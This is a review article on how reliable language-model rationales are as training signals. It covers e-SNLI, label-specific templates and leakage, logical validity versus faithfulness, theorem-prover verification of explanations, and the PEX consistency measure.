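# Are model-generated rationales reliable training signals? Logical consistency, validity and label-specific templates in language-model explanations

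## Rationales and how they are used in training

In research on language models, a rationale is free text that states the reason for an answer. Many researchers call this an "explanation". A long step-by-step rationale that a model writes before its answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Models produce rationales cheaply and in bulk, so developers use them to train another model (often a smaller one) or to improve the model that wrote them.

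A model can become more accurate by training on rationales that a careful reader would reject. This finding casts doubt on the assumption that models improve by learning good reasoning from the rationales. In such cases, the useful part may be something more superficial, such as wording that tends to go with one answer.

### Natural language inference

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task with two sentences and three possible labels. The first sentence, the premise, is assumed to be true. The label is entailment if the premise makes the second sentence, the hypothesis, true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a standard dataset, has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

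Take one SNLI pair. The premise is "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages." The hypothesis is "The sisters are hugging goodbye while holding to go packages after just eating lunch." The correct label is neutral. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that each copy wrote explanations for one label only. For this pair they got:

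| Label to support | Generated explanation |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "Sisters are women." |
| Contradiction | (in paraphrase) A goodbye hug means that the two are not embracing. |
| Neutral | "Two women embracing does not imply they are sisters hugging goodbye." |

The first explanation is true, but it states the implication in the wrong direction. Getting from the premise to the hypothesis would require women to be sisters. The second is false, since a goodbye hug is an embrace. The third supports the right label but doesn't mention the lunch, and its phrase "does not imply" would fit almost any neutral pair.

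### e-SNLI and the first gap between labels and reasons

The training text for those three generators came from e-SNLI. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built this dataset by adding human-written explanations to SNLI, one for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The explanations were written by 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the correct label before writing, so they were justifying an answer they already had. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, lists e-SNLI at about 569,000 annotated pairs, far more than any other free-text dataset in its tables.

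The workers first highlighted the words that mattered, under rules that depended on the label: at least one premise word for entailment, at least one word in each sentence for contradiction, and only hypothesis words for neutral. They then wrote an explanation using at least half of the highlighted words. A browser check blocked entries shorter than three tokens (roughly, words) and copies of the premise or hypothesis. The instructions called for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women", rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women."

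Some workers still filled in a formula, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for near matches to a list of such formulas and collected new explanations for the matches, which made up 11% of the dataset. They also graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, giving partial marks to those that covered only some of the required points, and found an error rate of 9.62%.

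Camburu and colleagues also trained the first models on e-SNLI. These were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that transformers have since displaced, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. One model, PredictAndExplain, outputs a label and then an explanation conditioned on that label. The other, ExplainThenPredict, generates an explanation from the two sentences, and a separate classifier then predicts the label from the explanation alone. They built ExplainThenPredict both with and without attention, a mechanism that weights particular input words at each step of writing. They graded the explanations for the first 100 test items by hand, again giving partial credit.

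| Model | Label accuracy, full test set | Explanations marked correct, first 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| PredictAndExplain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| ExplainThenPredict, plain | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| ExplainThenPredict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The 34.68% covers only the 80 items that PredictAndExplain labelled correctly, so the model gave both a right label and a right reason for about 28 of the 100 items. It is less clear which items the other two models' percentages cover, though Kumar and Talukdar also treat the 64.27% as a share of correctly labelled items. On either reading, the models' labels were right much more often than their reasons.

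Part of the difference between the rows comes from model selection. Camburu and colleagues chose the PredictAndExplain settings by label accuracy alone, and the ExplainThenPredict settings by how well the model predicted the words of human explanations. ExplainThenPredict's label accuracy was two points lower, but its share of correct explanations was nearly twice as high. On MultiNLI, which covers many more genres of text than SNLI, PredictAndExplain still reached 57% label accuracy, against a chance level of about a third, but only 1.92% of its explanations were correct among the correctly labelled items in a sample of 100.

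Camburu and colleagues also tested a model that received only the hypothesis, so it could not compare it with the premise. The model still got 66 of the first 100 labels right, because SNLI's writers tended to use certain words with certain labels. "Sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. A matching model that generated explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. They concluded that models can use shallow cues in the input to produce correct labels far more easily than correct explanations. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the explanations contain shallow cues of their own.

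Large pretrained models soon did better. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, to write a label followed by an explanation. The model reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, and crowd raters accepted 90% of its explanations, against 78% of the dataset's own. The raters answered yes or no to whether an explanation supported the predicted label, so these percentages are not on the same scale as the 2018 ones. The model's explanations also overlapped with the dataset's wording more than human explanations did, and Narang and colleagues suspected that it had picked up spurious features of that wording. Results were weaker with only a handful of training examples. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasovic, Beltagy and colleagues (2022) found that raters judged at most 51% of generated explanations plausible,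 with GPT-3 as the generator, compared with 76% of human ones.

### Seven ways to use a rationale

In the schemas below, x is the input, y the correct answer, ŷ the model's own answer and e the rationale.

| Arrangement | Schema |
|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict | x → e, then e → ŷ (or x, e → ŷ) |
| Predict-then-explain | x → ŷ, then x, ŷ → e |
| Joint generation | x → (ŷ, e), from one model |
| Explanation as extra input | x, e → ŷ |
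| Fine-tuning on a teacher's rationales | teacher: x → (e, ŷ); student trains on x → (e, ŷ) |
| Self-training | model: x → (e, ŷ); if ŷ = y, the same model trains on x → (e, y) |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | model: x → (e, ŷ); reward 1 if ŷ = y, else 0 |

The first two differ in whether the model has a label when it writes the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call writing without a label "reasoning" and writing for a given label "rationalizing". In explain-then-predict, the label depends on the explanation, and Camburu and colleagues argued that this design gives better grounds for believing that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. Kumar and Talukdar disagreed, arguing that the first model must already have inferred the correct label to explain it, and that the second model then only has to recognise the form of the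 explanation. This objection is serious on e-SNLI, where the wording of an explanation usually reveals the label.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a classifier to predict the answer from human-written rationales, then tested it on model-generated ones. On CoS-E, a commonsense question-answering dataset, the classifier recovered the correct answer 62.00% of the time when a single model had produced the answer and rationale together, and 53.47% of the time when the rationale came from a model that had never been trained on answers. On e-SNLI, the difference was about one percentage point.

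Kumar and Talukdar's system rationalizes every candidate label by writing an explanation for each, as in the table of the embracing women. A classifier then chooses among the labels. Two of the three explanations are necessarily for wrong labels, so the system produces bad explanations by design and the classifier has to handle them.

Joint generation trains one network on both outputs. A common objective is a weighted sum of two losses, each of which measures how badly the network predicts its target:

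L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

PredictAndExplain used this objective with α = 0.6, so it is both a joint model and a predict-then-explain model. WT5 didn't need a second loss because it treats the label and explanation as a single string.

When the explanation serves as extra input, a person or a model must supply it at test time. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warn that human explanations often reveal the label directly, so an apparent improvement in the model can really come from paid human labelling. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, appended model-generated explanations to 840 e-SNLI pairs and instructed the generating models not to hint at the label. Explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote without seeing examples raised the average accuracy of four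 small classifiers by 19.4 points over no explanation, but left it 9.6 points below the accuracy with human explanations.

### What developers do in 2025 and 2026

The first four arrangements mostly belong to research on classifiers. Current reasoning models are usually trained with fine-tuning on long traces, distillation from a teacher and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find these methods repeatedly in the public reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron. The resulting models are a kind of explain-then-predict system, because they produce the trace first and the answer depends on both the question and the trace.

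*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes standard distillation as training a smaller student model on prompts, traces and answers that a teacher model generates. The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, so it imitates more than the argument. According to Li and colleagues, it also picks up how the teacher breaks up problems, expresses uncertainty, formats its text and when it stops. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a 2026 report on a model that runs on personal devices, describes a variant in which the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token.

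Sometimes the teacher model sees the correct answer before it writes the rationale. For one of its baselines, *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer, asked for a short summary of the steps leading to that answer, beginning with the word "Okay", and used the summaries as training data. This is rationalizing in Hase and colleagues' sense. The e-SNLI workers also knew the answer before they explained it.

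Self-training uses no separate teacher and typically keeps only the model's own rationales that reach the known answer. *PaperGym* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a newer, related method called on-policy self-distillation, in which the same model acts as teacher and student. The model is given the answer when it acts as teacher but only the problem when it acts as student, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

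*PaperGym* calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the dominant way to train for reasoning after pretraining. "Verifiable" means that a program checks the outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives examples: whether the math answer matched, whether the tests passed. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

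Suppose three of eight attempts reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.375, so those three get a positive advantage and the other five a negative one. As *PaperGym* points out, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A mistaken step in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

Recent recipes use these methods in sequence. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that includes reasoning and tool-use traces, followed by four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three stages rely almost entirely on problems with checkable answers.

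### Three meanings of "reliable"

Rationales can be a reliable training signal in the sense that training on them raises accuracy. Researchers can test this by training a model with and without the rationales and comparing scores on held-out tasks. The results for e-SNLI were mixed. PredictAndExplain scored 83.96%, no better than the 84.01% the same network scored without explanations. But when Camburu and colleagues reused its internal sentence representations for ten other tasks, it did significantly better on four and worse on one. In 2021, Hase and Bansal wrote that none of the studies they reviewed had improved task accuracy by using natural-language explanations as extra training targets. That conclusion no longer holds given the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, at least for long traces on problems with checkable answers.

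"Reliable" can also mean that a model trained on the rationales learns sound reasoning, so that its steps remain sound on new problems. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, as the 2018 table suggests. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish capability from mechanism, since a correct answer may show that a model can solve a task without showing which part of the training text produced that ability.

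The word can also refer to the trained model's explanation, which a reader may want to rely on as an account of why the model gave its answer. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that their training does not guarantee that the explanation is such an account, and that the model might just make up one that sounds reasonable.

In the example of the embracing women, a model trained on thousands of sentences of the form "A does not imply B" may label the pair neutral, which improves its accuracy. It may still fail on a new pair that depends on the difference between women and sisters. Even if it succeeds, the sentence it generates about sisters may have had no part in producing the label.

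## Logical consistency, validity, soundness and faithfulness

A reader can check whether a rationale is valid and sound using its text and some knowledge of the world. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model that wrote the rationale, so a reader can't establish it from the text alone.

### Validity and soundness

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid but unsound, because both premises are false.

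An invalid argument can have true premises and a true conclusion. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, all popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Every line was true during his papacy, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a gardener could also live at the Vatican without being pope. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the rationale supports it.

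In NLI, the explanation adds premises to the one that the task supplies. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, give the usual definition for an entailment item. With premise P, explanation E and hypothesis h, the explanation is valid if and only if

P ∪ E ⊨ h

which means that P and E together entail h. NLI takes P as true, so a valid explanation is also sound if E is true.

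For a contradiction item, the explanation has to prove "not h":

P ∪ E ⊨ ¬h

An explanation for a contradiction is valid if, together with the premise, it proves the hypothesis false. Showing that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise isn't enough, because that is also true of neutral items. For example, if the premise is "A man is jogging" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping," the explanation "Nobody can jog and sleep at the same time" is valid because it and the premise prove that the man is not sleeping.

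For a neutral item, P and E must entail neither h nor ¬h. This is usually shown by describing two situations that both fit the premise, one in which h is true and one in which it is false. For example, the two women embracing with their to-go packages could be sisters or friends. A failed search for a proof is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed one. The formal condition is much too easy to meet. "Grass is green" would pass as an explanation of why the pair is neutral, because it gives no information about the two women. A useful explanation has to name the detail that the premise leaves open, but the formal condition doesn't require this.

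Some researchers ask people for a looser judgement. An explanation has logical consistency if a person judges that it supports the true label, given the premise and hypothesis. Logicians use "consistent" differently, for statements that can all be true together. Raters can fill in obvious unstated premises without noticing, so an explanation they judge logically consistent may still be formally invalid. Validity of assumption is a still weaker criterion, which requires only that the explanation shows an understanding of the premise.

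### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Neither property depends on whether the explanation's argument is valid.

Take the jogging man again, and suppose that a model answers "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", a word that mostly appears in SNLI's contradictions. It could give any of these explanations:

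| Explanation | Valid | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone who jogs is in a race, and nobody in a race is asleep." | Yes | No | No |
| "Nobody can jog and sleep at the same time." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The hypothesis contains 'sleeping', so it contradicts the premise." | No | No | Yes |

The second explanation would satisfy almost any reader. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on explanations for vision-language tasks, points out that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. The third explanation is bad reasoning, but it is the only one that would let a user predict that the model will probably also answer "contradiction" when the premise is "A man is taking a nap."

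Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they wouldn't need the explanation. On this view, human ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Showing that explanations are useful does not show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model decided.

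Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, with tests that rely on assumptions. One assumption is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so explanations that vary widely across such inputs count as unfaithful. Such tests can refute faithfulness with a single counterexample but can hardly ever prove it, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating it as a matter of degree. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

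Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as scored by GPT-4o, and a causal measure of faithfulness on e-SNLI and the commonsense dataset ComVE, but urges caution because the sample was small. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a reason to expect the opposite, since training on human preferences may reward explanations for being convincing at the expense of accuracy.

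### Checking human explanations by hand

Models often learn to explain from human-written explanations, so it matters how many of those are valid. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, developed Explanation Entailment Verification to measure this and applied it to e-SNLI and two science question-answering datasets, Worldtree and QASC. Explanations average one sentence in e-SNLI, two in QASC and six in Worldtree.

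The annotators first restate each item as a set of premises and one conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the conclusion is the question with the correct answer filled in. They then translate the sentences into logic, treating each verb as an event with participants, and decide whether the premises entail the conclusion.

In one e-SNLI item, the premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." Without the smile and the background, the translation is roughly:

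- P: Woman(a) ∧ Violin(b) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, a) ∧ Patient(e, b)
- E: for every x, Violin(x) → Instrument(x)
- h: there are some x, y and e such that Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

Here a is the woman, b is the violin and e is the event of playing. Applying E to b shows that b is an instrument, and h follows. The proof needs both P and E, so the annotators classed this explanation as "valid and non-redundant".

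An explanation is "valid, but redundant" if the proof doesn't need all of its premises, or if the conclusion just repeats one of them. For example, the e-SNLI explanation for "Four people are bandaging a head wound" and "People are bandaging an injured head" is "People are bandaging an injured head wound", which adds nothing.

The remaining three classes are for invalid arguments. "Missing plausible premise" means that adding a reasonable premise would make the argument valid. The example is a Worldtree question about which trait of bean plants is unaffected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is inherited, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.

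The explanation's last statement doesn't rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics. For the proof to work, the statement has to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, a reading Valentino and colleagues charitably accept. Even then, the question is about *changes* in the environment, while the explanation mentions only the environment. The proof therefore needs a further premise that if a change in the environment affects a trait, then the environment affects that trait.

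"Logical error" covers explanations that confuse "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or that reverse an implication. In one QASC example, the question is what group chordates belong to, and the given answer is "vertebrates". The explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system, but a shared property doesn't show that one group belongs to the other. The answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates. "No discernible argument" covers invalid explanations with neither an obvious missing premise nor a simple error.

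| Class (% of explanations) | e-SNLI | QASC | Worldtree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 31.37 | 17.65 | 12.24 | 20.42 |
| Valid, but redundant | 31.37 | 7.84 | 26.53 | 21.91 |
| Missing plausible premise | 17.65 | 21.57 | 38.78 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 17.65 | 6.12 | 11.19 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 35.29 | 16.33 | 20.47 |
| **All invalid** | 37.25 | 74.51 | 61.23 | 57.66 |

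Valentino and colleagues report a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but their percentages are not all whole numbers, as they would be with samples of that size. The percentages are consistent with 49 explanations for Worldtree and 51 each for QASC and e-SNLI, which would mean that 87 of 151 explanations were invalid. Two percentages in the paper's prose also differ from its table (62.74% invalid for QASC and 31.37% valid for e-SNLI). The table is more reliable because its rows add up.

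The samples are small, so the results are rough. For e-SNLI, 19 of 51 explanations were invalid, which is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 51%. The annotators also had to judge borderline cases, and they chose the same class for only 70% to 75% of the items they both checked.

The paper's main finding is that most of the explanations are invalid, but this result comes from the two question-answering datasets. In e-SNLI, 63% were valid, although half of those were redundant. The e-SNLI sample contained only entailment items, so it gives no estimate for contradiction or neutral pairs.

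### Do unstated premises count as a fault?

People rarely state everything their arguments depend on. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" is a good inference, though some logicians would say it contains the implicit premise "All bachelors are unmarried." If explanations in NLI datasets are like this, judging them by formal validity makes them look worse than they are.

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Brun and Rott (2013), in *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, distinguish arguments that are valid as stated, those that become valid once the reader accounts for the author's background beliefs, and those that are invalid even then. They add that readers can be more or less charitable in deciding what an author believes, so the same argument may have several reasonable interpretations.

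The objection is serious, because the average share of faulty explanations falls from 58% to 32% if those missing a plausible premise count as acceptable. The share falls from 37% to 20% in e-SNLI and from 61% to 22% in Worldtree. It is still 53% in QASC, so omitted common knowledge can't account for most of the faults there.

Charity in supplying missing premises also needs limits. Jacquette (1996) points out in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes* that any enthymeme becomes valid if the reader adds the premise "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion." Adding such a premise would make every explanation in the table valid. Valentino and colleagues' requirement that the missing premise be plausible is therefore essential, even though it makes the result depend on the annotator's judgement.

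Adding a missing premise can make an argument valid but unsound. A logic page from Lander University uses the example "Mary does well because she pays attention." To be strictly valid, this argument needs the premise that all attentive people do well, which is false. It is more charitable to read the sentence as a claim about what is likely. Many everyday explanations are of this kind, so deductive validity isn't the right test for them.

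Whether an argument is missing a premise also depends on the logic used. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give the example that if you have to hand in an assignment, then you are allowed to hand it in. This inference needs an extra premise in first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"). It is valid without one in KD, a logic designed for reasoning about obligations, because KD has a built-in rule that obligation implies permission.

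### Checking explanations with a theorem prover

Translating explanations by hand is slow and requires experts. Quan and colleagues automated the work in 2024 with a system called Explanation-Refiner, which combines a language model with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. It works in a loop:

1. The language model translates the explanation into axioms, the premise into assumptions and the hypothesis into a goal. If Isabelle reports a syntax error, the model tries to correct it.
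2. The model sketches a proof in ordinary language and then writes it as formal steps.
3. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all go through, the explanation counts as valid.
4. If a step fails, the system returns that step and the error message to the model, which revises the explanation. The loop then starts again, for up to ten rounds.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents the same group's improved system, Faithful-Refiner. The model now parses each sentence's grammar before translating it, and Isabelle runs several automatic provers to search for a proof. If they find none, the model extracts the logical relations in the explanation and uses them to plan a more detailed proof, so that the feedback identifies the gap more precisely.

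In one of their examples of a returned step, the premise describes a man and a woman on a park bench, the hypothesis is "People outside", and the explanation says that a man and a woman are at the park. The provers could not derive the hypothesis because no axiom linked men and women to people or parks to being outside, so the next revision has to supply such links.

Both papers tested 100 items from each dataset. The table gives the share of explanations that passed before and after revision:

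| System and language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The final rates suggest that prover feedback is good at getting models to fill gaps. The initial rates are harder to interpret. Valentino and colleagues' annotators found 63% of e-SNLI explanations valid, compared with at most 41% here, and 39% of Worldtree explanations, compared with 7%. The samples may differ, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from translation. With Explanation-Refiner, the initial e-SNLI rate ranged from 13% to 31% in the 2025 tests, depending only on which language model was used. In the 2024 tests, Llama2-70b successfully refined 7% of e-SNLI explanations on its own and 65% when GPT-4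 translated them.

Errors in formalisation can therefore make a good explanation fail. They can also make a bad one pass, which is more worrying because the prover cannot detect the error. If the model translates "some animals are mammals" as "all animals are mammals", the proof may succeed by using a claim that isn't in the explanation. Faithful-Refiner includes a step in which the language model checks for such mistakes. When Quan and colleagues removed this step from the DeepSeek-V3 version, the share of QASC explanations that passed rose from 90% to 93%, but a hand check found that errors in words like "all" and "some" also rose by ten percentage points, to 35% of the translations.

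Contradictory axioms are another danger, since in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Faithful-Refiner checks for contradictions by replacing the conclusion with "False" and running the provers. If the provers derive "False", the axioms contradict each other and any proof from them is uninformative.

More recent work measures how often formalisations that pass the prover are also faithful to the text. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, used a similar loop but revised the formalisation instead of the explanation, and added checks on meaning. On e-SNLI, the prover accepted 99.7% of the final outputs, but only 63.3% were both accepted and judged faithful to the original text by a language model. That judge is unreliable, as it agreed with human annotators on only about 70% of e-SNLI cases. In a separate hand check, revision corrected the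 formalisations of 16% of the problems but broke those of another 8%, raising the share that were correct from 44% to 52%. The checks on meaning missed one revision that added the premise that somebody is human, which is a reasonable guess but wasn't in the source.

The computer-checked mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are guaranteed to be valid, because the argument itself is written in the checker's formal language.

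A prover also can't check whether an explanation is true. In a 2024 human review of the refined explanations, Quan and colleagues found false statements only in QASC, in about 2% of cases. One was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs." Snakes are tetrapods, so a prover would derive from this axiom that snakes have four limbs, which is valid but unsound. As for faithfulness, the loop is designed to produce an explanation that supports the given answer, regardless of how a model reached it. The "faithful" in Faithful-Refiner refers to the translation into logic.

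### Does the explanation favour its own answer?

Explanations should also distinguish the correct answer from its alternatives. Valentino and colleagues checked this in the two multiple-choice datasets. In 27% of the Worldtree sample and 49% of the QASC sample, more than one answer was plausible and the explanation gave no reason to prefer the correct one.

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) turns this idea into a measure for model-generated explanations. The task is to decide whether an online review is truthful or deceptive. In the opening example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is truthful and then why it is deceptive, and cites the review's positive language both times. Zhao and Daumé argue that an explanation can't be faithful if it supports an answer and its opposite equally well.

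The measure, prediction-explanation consistency or PEX, compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the explanation. With q as the question, a as the model's answer and e as the explanation, the score is:

PEX = log [M(a | q, e) / M(¬a | q, e)] − log [M(a | q) / M(¬a | q)]

M is the probability the model assigns. The first term is the log-odds of the answer after the model has read the explanation, and the second is the log-odds before. The score is positive if the explanation made the model more confident in its answer and negative if it made the model less confident.

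Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a review is truthful, so the odds are 4 to 1. After reading its own explanation, it gives 60%, or 1.5 to 1. The score, using natural logarithms, is log 1.5 − log 4, or about −0.98. The model would still call the review truthful, but the explanation has made that answer less probable. Following earlier work on weighing evidence, Zhao and Daumé regard a score above 2 as consistent. In this example, the probability would have to rise from 80% to about 97%.

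They fine-tuned three models to detect fake reviews, then tested them on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon. The share of explanations with scores below zero was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral. They count these explanations as inconsistent, which gives their reported range of 62% to 86%. The score measures changes in a model's confidence, not whether a conclusion follows, so these figures don't show how many explanations are illogical.

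A negative score may also have a less serious cause. Log-odds are very sensitive near certainty, so a drop from 99% to 97% gives a score of −1.12, worse than the drop from 80% to 60%. Fine-tuning often makes classifiers very confident, and because these models learned to classify reviews without explanations, the unfamiliar format alone could lower their confidence a little. An explanation that accurately points to a feature of the review also gives the model no new information, because the review is already part of the question, so it could be faithful and still score close to zero.

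The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé compared three versions and found rank correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 between them. They call the measure relatively robust, which seems too strong for the lower correlations. They also tested only yes-or-no questions about fake reviews, where an explanation gives evidence for the answer but rarely proves it, so the percentages may not apply to NLI.

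PEX can serve as a training signal too. Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer high-scoring ones to low-scoring ones. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, though Mistral's average on TripAdvisor remained negative. To test whether the explanations had become more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained student models on them to imitate the original model's answers, then tested the students without explanations. The new explanations improved the students' F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 1.5 to 9.7 points over the old ones.

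The improvement suggests that the new explanations contain more information about how the original model classifies reviews. But a model could also raise its PEX score without giving better reasons. An explanation that begins "This review is truthful because" would probably make the model more confident that the review is truthful, whatever came after "because".

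## Label-specific templates and label leakage

A label-specific template is wording that tends to go with one label, such as "does not imply" for neutral. Such templates are one cause of label leakage, which occurs when an explanation reveals the label to someone who hasn't seen the premise or hypothesis. An explanation can also leak the label by stating it directly.

### The templates in e-SNLI

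*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford et al., 2019) lists 28 templates, compiled by hand from e-SNLI, that match most of the dataset's explanations. In these templates, X and Y stand for the key words or phrases.

| Label | Templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13 | "X is a type of Y", "X implies Y", "X is a rephrasing of Y", "if X, then Y", "X must be Y" |
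| Neutral | 6 | "not all X are Y", "just because X doesn't mean Y", "X is not necessarily Y", "X does not imply Y" |
| Contradiction | 9 | "cannot be X and Y at the same time", "either X or Y", "X is not Y", "X is the opposite of Y" |

Nobody told the workers to use these templates, which Camburu and colleagues call a natural consequence of the task and of SNLI. NLI has only three labels, and English has a few ordinary ways to express each relation. Someone explaining why a woman with a violin is a woman with an instrument will write that a violin is an instrument. For a neutral pair, they will write that one thing doesn't imply another, and for a contradiction, that two things can't both be true. The instruction to write self-contained explanations probably contributed too, because it pushed workers to spell out the relation.

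Single words do not always identify the label. The 2018 paper that introduced e-SNLI opens with three sample explanations that all use "imply". Leaning over a truck "implies" touching it (entailment), "child does not imply daughter" (neutral), and holding a stick "implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" (contradiction). To tell these labels apart, a classifier has to use both the presence and the position of "not".

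The filter that made workers rewrite 11% of the explanations had a narrower target. It used 56 templates, by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, built around the entire premise or hypothesis, such as "The fact that [premise] does not imply [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues replaced any explanation whose edit distance to one of these templates was below 10, meaning that fewer than 10 insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one into the other.

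The filter would accept the same formula if a worker put a few key words into it. It would also accept GPT-2's explanation for the women with the to-go packages, "Two women embracing does not imply they are sisters hugging goodbye", because that explanation omits so much of both sentences.

Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that an explanation can follow a template and still be informative. They recommend that when people naturally explain a task in a fixed form, dataset builders adopt the form openly and warn users that it can affect models trained on the data. The argument seems right for human readers. "A violin is an instrument" follows a template, and it is also the premise the proof needs. But the template may be easier for a model to learn than the facts about violins. As one sign of this, Wiegreffe and Marasović cite models trained on e-SNLI explanations that also wrote template-like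 explanations for a related task, in which new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion.

### Reading the label from the explanation alone

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict SNLI labels from the explanation alone. It labeled 96.83% of the test set correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same kind of network when it saw the premise and hypothesis instead. The explanations predicted the labels better than the sentences they explained, which makes sense because their writers had already seen the labels.

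Hase and colleagues later used T5 to estimate that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E. These figures include some correct guesses, because an explanation counts as leaking whenever T5 predicts the answer correctly from it, and random guessing among three labels would succeed a third of the time.

Some explanations don't reveal the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park."

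A sound explanation usually reveals its label, so the classifier's 96.83% doesn't show that e-SNLI is full of empty formulas. "Nobody can jog and sleep at the same time" is a good reason, and it also shows that the pair is a contradiction. The classifier would probably still score very highly if every explanation in e-SNLI were flawless, but it could also do so if every explanation had the right template filled with nonsense.

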